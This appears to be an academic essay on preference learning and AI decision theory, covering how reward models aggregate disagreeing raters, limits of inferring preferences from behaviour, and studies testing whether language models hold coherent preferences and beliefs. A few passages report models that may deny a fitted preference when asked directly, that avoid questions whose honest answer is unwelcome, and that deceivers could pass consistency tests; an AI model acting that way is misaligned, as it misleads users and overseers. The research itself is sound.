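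The model also assumes a strong form of transitivity. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, A must beat C 90% of the time. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives the same exponential rule for choices among three or more actions. His main assumption is that the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference in their values, regardless of the other options. Pitis acknowledges that this is implausible for near-duplicates. Under this rule, someone equally likely to take a taxi or a train would take the train only a third of the time if a second, identical taxi were available.

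### When people disagree

Reward models usually pool comparisons from many people. Suppose 60% of them rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Share preferring it to the first rival | Share preferring it to the second rival | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% (over B) | 60% (over C) | 60% |
| B | 40% (over A) | 100% (over C) | 70% |
| C | 40% (over A) | 0% (over B) | 20% |

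Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the learned reward ranks answers by this average, which voting theorists call the Borda score. B therefore gets the highest reward, although most people prefer A. If C had not been a candidate, A would have come first. The ranking of A and B thus depends on which other answers happen to be candidates, and adding near-copies of an answer can also change it. Favouring B is defensible as a compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but the designers may not realise that they have chosen a voting rule.

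Cycles cause a further problem. If three people hold the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, which earlier described one person's changing moods, their majority preferences form a cycle with equal margins. The model's best fit then gives all three answers the same reward, as if everyone were indifferent. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Liu and colleagues that, under general assumptions about how preferences vary, majority cycles become almost certain at large scale. But the preferences of people who share standards of accuracy or courtesy vary less freely, so the proof does not establish how common cycles are in actual data.

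The main alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, does not assign each answer a single score. As *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes it, the first stage learns a model of which answer people prefer in each pair. The second looks for a policy that no rival policy would beat on average. In the three-way cycle, that policy gives each answer a third of the time. According to *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), such mixing is unavoidable when no answer wins a majority against all others. That paper instead treats the problem as a game in which one policy moves first and another responds. Comparing every pair of answers also takes a lot of computation. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a model by Zhang and colleagues that represents cycles using computation that grows in proportion to the number of answers rather than its square.

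Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compared how much average utility alignment methods can lose in the worst case. They assumed that each user follows a Bradley–Terry model with utilities between 0 and 1, multiplied by a number β that measures how sharply choices track utility. When β is 10, Nash learning guarantees about a fifth of the best achievable average utility, and no method can guarantee more if each user makes only one comparison. For standard reward learning, the worst-case ratio between the best average and the one achieved can grow exponentially with β when the system must stay close to its original behaviour. We can infer little about a typical chatbot from these worst cases, but they show that some of the loss comes from the data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports the related result that pairwise choices alone cannot identify what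 kinds of people made them, which requires rankings of at least three answers.

### What behaviour leaves open

A system could also try to learn what people want by watching what they do, as revealed preference theorists do with shoppers. In AI this is called inverse reinforcement learning. But people make systematic mistakes, so an observer has to infer both a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that every reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

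The traveller who forgets to set her alarm and misses her flight may want to catch it but be forgetful, may want to miss it and be highly competent, or may want nothing and just do what she does. Watching her for longer would not show which is true, because each explanation can be extended to fit whatever she does next. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows how she would act in every situation.

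Scientists usually deal with rival explanations by preferring the simplest, and the more surprising part of the paper is that this fails too. Measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation has to contain enough information to generate the behaviour. Given a description of the behaviour, a few more lines of code are enough for each of these:

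- a planner that ignores rewards and produces this behaviour, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does;
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person actually does.

These explanations are therefore about as simple as possible. A sensible account would take more code because it would have to specify details such as when she forgets and how badly she misjudges time. And for any sensible account, there is an equally simple one that reverses both the reward and the planner, so that she wants the opposite and is bad at getting it. A machine that acted on the reversed account would try to make her miss flights.

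Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible accounts are more complex, and support this with evidence about the intricacy of human biases. The result about reversed accounts does not depend on this conjecture. They conclude that observers must bring "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Lewis's interpreter relies on such assumptions when crediting people with reasonable attitudes, and so does anyone who says that a friend forgot her alarm. Asking the friend does not remove the need for such assumptions, because her answer is more behaviour, which we have to assume is sincere.

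Most later methods assume a pattern of human error rather than finding a way around the result. The Bradley–Terry model, for example, assumes that people err at random, and more often when the options are close in value. If people consistently favour long or flattering answers by mistake, the reward model will treat these mistakes as preferences.

A similar gap remains when designers try to make the system's own attitudes coherent. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using representation theorems to test and train AI models without human labels, by penalizing incoherence. One penalty is the largest sure loss, per unit staked, that a Dutch book could inflict on the model. A model that assigns probability 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain has a penalty of 0.1. Another penalty uses Afriat's theorem to check whether choices from different budgets fit some utility function. A model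 with zero penalties would be coherent on the questions tested, but Andrews stresses that its beliefs and aims could still be terrible.

### Deciding with limited computation

All these methods can require more calculation than a machine has time for. Herbert Simon, who worked on both economics and AI, argued in the 1950s that people satisfice, meaning that they set an aspiration level and take the first option that reaches it. For example, a driver who wants a parking space within five minutes' walk takes the first one she finds instead of searching the town for the best one.

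I. J. Good, whose theorem about free evidence appeared earlier, kept the idea of maximising but subtracted the utility lost through time spent thinking. Suppose the best route a taxi has found so far has an expected utility of 70 after one second of planning, 80 after two, 84 after three and 85 after four, and each second of delay reduces utility by 3. The net values are 67, 74, 75 and 73, so the taxi should stop planning after three seconds. But this calculation also takes time, and so does deciding whether to do it.

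Russell and his colleagues avoided this regress by assessing the program rather than individual acts. A program is boundedly optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would have a higher expected utility in the environment it faces. Suppose one program always finds a route worth 100, but in three cases out of ten it finishes too late and the utility is 0. Another uses a rough rule that yields 80 in nine cases out of ten and 20 in the other. The first averages 70 and the second 74, so the rough rule is better, although an observer who saw only the case where it picks a bad route would call that choice irrational. Because the designer has compared the programs in advance, the taxi does not have to.

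Bounded optimality is an attractive standard for machines because we can choose their programs, but it is hard to meet. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi describe a weaker version, asymptotic bounded optimality, and an alternative, metareasoning, in which a system decides as it runs how much effort to spend on a problem. Bounded optimality also leaves the utilities to the designer, so it does not help decide whose preferences they should represent.

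### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI systems should not aim to satisfy human preferences. On their view, a ranking of outcomes omits the reasons behind it. People's preferences rest on values such as honesty or friendship, which they may find incomparable, and people often construct a preference only when asked for one. They also deny that rationality requires a person or a machine to maximise expected utility. They propose instead that a system should meet normative standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate those standards. A good assistant would then refuse to help with a fraud because the standards for its role forbid it, without first weighing the user's preferences against the victim's.

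Many researchers who still use rewards share part of this criticism. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, note that completeness excludes goals with incomparable values and that independence excludes some attitudes to risk. They recommend using rewards with these limits in mind and staying open to other ways of describing goals.

Defenders of preferences have a good reply to the charge that preferences omit values. A preference in Hausman's sense already takes account of duties and social roles, so someone can prefer that an assistant refuse to help with fraud. Comparisons are also practical because, as Halpern and colleagues observe, people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can define it. Standards do not remove disagreement, since somebody has to decide what an assistant's role includes. Halpern and colleagues point out that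 even a written "constitution" for a model is produced by combining people's preferences about principles, and a designer who set those preferences aside would be imposing her own.

These replies give better reasons to treat preferences as evidence than to treat them as a quantity to maximise. A hurried choice between two answers may reveal something about the standards people accept, but it may also reflect a mistake, a passing mood or the other answers on the list. Negotiated standards handle such cases better if people can agree on them. Otherwise, the negotiators will need some way of combining their preferences, which again raises the problems of voting.

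## Whether language models have preferences and beliefs in this sense

A language model trained on people's preferences may or may not have preferences of its own. To find out, researchers have used the same methods they use on people. They offer a model pairs of options, fit utilities to its choices, ask it for probabilities, and check whether its decisions match. Models are convenient to test because researchers can ask each question in a new conversation, so earlier answers can't influence later ones.

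### Utilities from forced choices

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) tested 23 language models on pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Each model had to say which state of the world it would prefer, answering only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question with the order reversed and recorded how often the model chose each event.

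To allow for inconsistent answers, they gave each event a utility that varies at random around an average. If μ is the average and σ² the variance, the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve up to that point. For example, if the averages are one unit apart and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

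Utilities of this kind predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1% of triples, compared with the quarter expected from random answers. Larger models' utilities for lotteries were also closer to the average utility of the possible outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's utilities implied that it valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States, though the model may deny such a preference when asked directly.

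Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that fitting a utility function to a fixed list proves little, because coherent values should also extend to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should still prefer A after an improvement to whatever made A attractive. They took outcomes from Mazeika's list and arranged weaker and stronger versions of each on a seven-step "ladder". Each step of 100 ladders then competed 20 times against each of 30 unrelated statements. A ladder passes against a given statement if the model never chooses a higher step less often than a lower one. The pass rates for three sizes of GPT-5.4 were:

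| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning before answering helped at every model size, but the largest model was not the most coherent. One stray answer out of 20 can make a ladder fail, so some of these failures are trivial. The two studies also conflict less than they seem to, because triples from a varied list mostly contain events that are far apart in utility, whereas neighbouring steps on a ladder are close together. A model could rank events reliably when their utilities are far apart but unreliably when they are close.

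### Preferred outcomes as rewards

If a model prefers one outcome to another, we might expect it to work harder for the first. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They first repeated the forced choices with religions, animal species, countries and policies. On average, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for checking.

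They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts or reports on technical failures, or to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. One version named an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking, and the other named one from the bottom third. Three other language models judged the two entries without seeing the promised outcome. For comparison, Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt:

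| Change to the prompt | Share of comparisons won by the changed version |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome in place of a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| An added instruction to try hard | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" in place of "a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause in place of no cause | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The models worked no better when offered preferred outcomes than when offered none, which rules out the explanation that even the low-ranked outcomes were attractive. The models also had room to improve, since a plain instruction made their work better. Harmful causes made the work worse even though they were as fictional as the sponsor, which counts against the explanation that the models had no reason to believe in the sponsor. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that training had probably taught the models to avoid helping,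 so that effect may be a trained reaction and not a sign that the models weigh outcomes.

Preferences about a model's own activities may be different. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models choose between tasks and then do the one they chose. In one experiment, models chose between doing a task a set number of times and doing it twice as many times. They chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. In another, they chose which of two questions to answer. They favoured questions that would elicit the kind of text they write when free to write anything, and avoided those whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. The gap between the most and least popular kinds of question was typically large enough that a model would choose the most popular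 kind over the least popular 97% of the time. More capable models had stronger preferences with fewer cycles.

Wang and colleagues compare this design to economic experiments that pay subjects according to their choices. The comparison is imperfect because almost anyone minds losing money, but having to sort a longer list matters to the models only if they mind sorting lists, and the experiment was partly meant to establish whether they do. Still, the models did choose some kinds of work over others, which is closer to ordinary behaviour than judging hypothetical events.

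### Lotteries and prices

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Models that reasoned before answering violated the axioms less often. The researchers then studied one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, more closely. Its choice between a sure sum and a gamble switched sharply when their average returns were equal, and it weighted losses about the same as gains. But like Ellsberg's subjects, it strongly preferred a known even chance to an urn of unknown composition. A prompt that induced fear made it refuse almost every gamble.

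A failed test does not always show which axiom is violated. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that the Allais choices, which most people read as violating independence, can also come from an agent who obeys independence but cannot compare every pair of options, which is how Levi read them. A model that fails an "independence" test may therefore satisfy independence but have incomplete preferences.

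Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured strength of preference more directly. Before producing a word, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every word or part of a word that could come next. If the possible answers are A and B, with scores u(A) and u(B), then

P(A) / P(B) = e^((u(A) − u(B))/τ),

where τ is a setting, called temperature, that controls how random the output is. This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, so Buchanan and Foster treat the scores as utilities. They asked 12 models to choose between investments, such as one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 20%. Every model was averse to risk, though to different degrees, and their rankings were almost perfectly transitive. But moving an option to another place on the list, or adding a third option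 that was plainly worse than one of the others, could change how strongly a model preferred one option to another.

The formula alone does not make the scores utilities, since a model also has scores for "Paris" and "London" when it completes a sentence about the capital of France. Evidence for preferences has to come from the pattern across many menus. That pattern seems to depend on the task. Tak's model had almost no aversion to risk when it could reason about simple gambles, while all of Buchanan and Foster's models were risk-averse when they had to answer immediately about investments. The models also differ, so we can't tell how much of the contrast comes from the format. Buchanan and Foster also showed that further training could give a model almost any risk attitude they specified.

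Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether language models give consistent answers when asked about value in two ways. They gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked how much that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as good as another. Suppose a model's answers to the first question are $300 for room X and $250 for room Y, and the rooms cost $200 and $180. X then leaves the person $100 better off and Y only $70, so the model's answer to the second question should be that Y's price must fall by $30 to make it as good as X.

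For each of the six models, no single set of dollar values fitted all the answers. The best-fitting values missed by 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels. Depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question favoured opposite offers in 2% to 13% of comparisons. These reversals resemble the preference reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found in people. Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so we don't know whether the models are less consistent than people are. The models were also estimating somebody else's preferences, which an agent could do badly even if its own preferences were perfectly stable.

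### What a stated probability leaves out

A doctor who asks a model how likely a patient is to have heart disease wants the estimate that the model's advice depends on. The model might instead give a plausible number that has little to do with what it recommends. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised two tests for this mismatch that require no assumptions about the model's utilities.

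Their first test asks whether the stated probability contains all the information about the patient that the model's decision reflects. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 0.3 probability of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. In separate conversations, the model sees the same records and diagnoses the disease in 40 of these patients:

| Model's decision | Patients | Have the disease | Share |
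|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses heart disease | 40 | 18 | 45% |
| Does not | 60 | 12 | 20% |

The stated probability of 0.3 was accurate on average, but the model's decisions separated sicker patients from healthier ones within the group better than chance. The model must be using information that its stated probability leaves out, because it could not have done this if 0.3 were its actual degree of belief for each patient.

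The second test requires that, as the stated probability of disease rises, the model moves towards actions that are better if the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both tests exactly when its behaviour matches that of some roughly rational agent who really holds the stated beliefs.

They ran the tests on four medical tasks with GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, but the failures were often small. Using the model's decision as well as its stated probability to predict who was ill reduced the squared error by about 5% on average for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with more reasoning, and by 15% for Llama. Decisions clearly moved with stated probability in nine combinations, and clearly moved the wrong way in only one.

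Passing these tests would not prove that a model believes what it states, because a sophisticated deceiver could pass too. The tests also do not check whether a model's probabilities obey the laws of probability. When an attribute is unknown, such as whether a patient smokes, the model's probability that the patient is ill should equal the average of its probabilities of illness for each value of the attribute, weighted by the probability it assigns to each value. All the models often broke this rule, including those whose decisions fitted their stated probabilities well.

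### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat a stated probability as one imperfect sign of a hidden degree of belief. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each case they asked 16 questions in separate conversations, three about how likely the event was and 13 that required a decision.

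Many of the decisions were equivalent for an agent who maximises expected value. One prompt might tell the model to act if the probability is above one third. Another might offer a bet that gains two points or loses one, and a third might describe missing a case as twice as bad as a false alarm. In all three, such an agent would act when its degree of belief is above one third.

Smolin and Wilder assume that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all the answers about a case. The probability P of answering "yes" to a particular decision question is then given by

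log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × log(z / (1 − z)),

where a and b are fixed for each question and b is positive. If b is large, the model switches abruptly from "no" to "yes" as z passes a threshold, and if b is small, z makes little difference. After estimating these constants from some cases, an observer can take a new case, infer z from some of the answers, and predict the rest.

For the most capable models, the predictions ranked two cases with different answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A single stated probability supplied over 90% of the predictive power for the best models. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions. Predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, such as Gemma 3 4B, which also made equivalent decisions differently depending on the wording. These models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet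 than to act on a stated threshold.

A hospital formula that computes a risk score and compares it with a cut-off would also fit this description, and few people would say that the formula believes anything. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic can grant all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. But they predicted how the strongest models would respond to a new kind of instruction in a new subject, with no examples of either, and explained about 60% to 80% of the variation. A hospital formula can't respond to new instructions, which weakens the objection.

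They also had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before. The degree of belief thus belongs partly to the particular conversation, not just to the model.

### Training a model to act on its beliefs

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, studied whether small models can learn to combine beliefs with stated costs. Suppose acting unnecessarily costs c₁, failing to act when needed costs c₂, and the probability that action is needed is p. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p)c₁ and that of holding back is pc₂. Acting is at least as good when p is at or above

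p* = c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

In one of their cases, a student may drop out of university. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so a model should offer support if it puts the risk above 100/1,100, or about 0.09. If a model first puts the risk at 0.2 but does not offer support, it may have lowered its estimate to, say, 0.05 after seeing the costs, even though they are no evidence about the student. Or it may still put the risk at 0.2 and have misapplied the costs. To distinguish these faults, the researchers asked for a probability before mentioning any costs, and again alongside the decision.

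One study tested six models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families on cases from 20 datasets, with five pairs of costs and eight ways of describing them. When the models answered without working through the problem, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Mentioning costs also shifted their stated probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24 beyond random variation.

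The researchers then trained each model on its own earlier probabilities, paired with the decision that those probabilities required. The training data did not include the true outcomes, so the models learned to be coherent rather than accurate. After the models were trained to give short answers, the excess movement in their probabilities fell to between 0.02 and 0.12. When trained to write out the calculation, the three strongest models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar descriptions. Before training, they erred in only 5% to 8% of cases when asked to reason step by step, so smaller models gained more.

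The improvement in applying costs carried over to new subjects, but less well to new kinds of description. When training left out a whole class of descriptions, such as bets and trades, models giving short answers still misapplied the costs in 16% to 43% of cases. This suggests they had partly learned to recognise certain formats, and not just the rule. Training also taught models to notice when a prompt omitted a cost. When giving short answers, untrained models correctly identified what was missing, if anything, in 11% to 43% of cases, and trained models did so in 85% to 99.7%.

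The penalties for incoherence that Andrews proposes would cover a wider range of choices. One is based on Afriat's theorem. Suppose a shopper with £10 buys two loaves and four bottles of wine when bread costs £1 and wine £2. When the prices are reversed, she buys four loaves and two bottles. Each time, she could have bought the other basket for £8. Her choices conflict unless we ignore alternatives that cost at least 80% of her budget, so her penalty is 0.2. Another penalty covers beliefs and utilities together, by testing whether choices of investments that pay off in different states fit one probability function and one utility function. Nobody appears to have run that test on language models.

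These penalties are attractive because if a model's choices incur none, no further test of the same choices could show them to be irrational in that sense. But a small set of simple choices may miss violations that a richer set would reveal. GPT-3.5 scored almost perfectly on an earlier version of the shopping test, which involved only two goods and relatively few budgets. Andrews also warns that enforcing full expected utility theory would penalise caution about unknown probabilities, which some people might want a system to have. Weaker axioms would allow such caution.

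### Pattern, motive or interpretation

If a preference is a pattern of choice, capable models have preferences about tasks and described events, though rougher ones than their utility functions suggest. It is less clear whose preferences they are. Rawat notes that revealed preference theory assumes a single agent choosing from explicit budgets. In tests of language models, he adds, the prompt serves as something like a budget, and the results vary with the prompt, the version of the model and the subject. Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, because it is unclear whether answers given in different roles should agree. This is sensible, but it suggests that some of these preferences belong to the role rather than to the model.

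Choices alone are not enough to identify beliefs, as the farmer's bets showed. Smolin and Wilder fix the scale of z by tying it to the probabilities that models state, but someone who accepts only choices as evidence could rescale z and the thresholds together and still fit the same decisions.

If preferences are states that motivate, Zhou and Ackerman's result is the most important, and it counts against taking the forced choices as evidence of goals. Mazeika and colleagues could predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, but a system can contain information without that information affecting what it does. A better test would be to change that activity and see whether the choices change. Tak and colleagues did this for emotion, and found that adding a pattern associated with fear made a model more reluctant to gamble. This shows that internal states can affect a model's choices,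 but it does not identify a state that makes the model pursue one outcome over another. The evidence about belief is better, since a model's earlier reasoning systematically changes the probabilities it later gives and helps to predict its decisions.

An interpretationist can attribute beliefs to strong models, at least in simple decisions, because doing so predicts their answers well. Their desires are harder to identify. In many of these decisions the prompt stated the possible gains and losses, so the simplest desire to attribute to the models is the desire to do what the prompt asks. That desire also explains why telling the models to try hard improved their work, while linking the work to a cause they favoured did not. It does not explain why Wang's models chose to do less of a tedious task when the prompt let them decide how much to do, especially since training often rewards models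 for doing such work.
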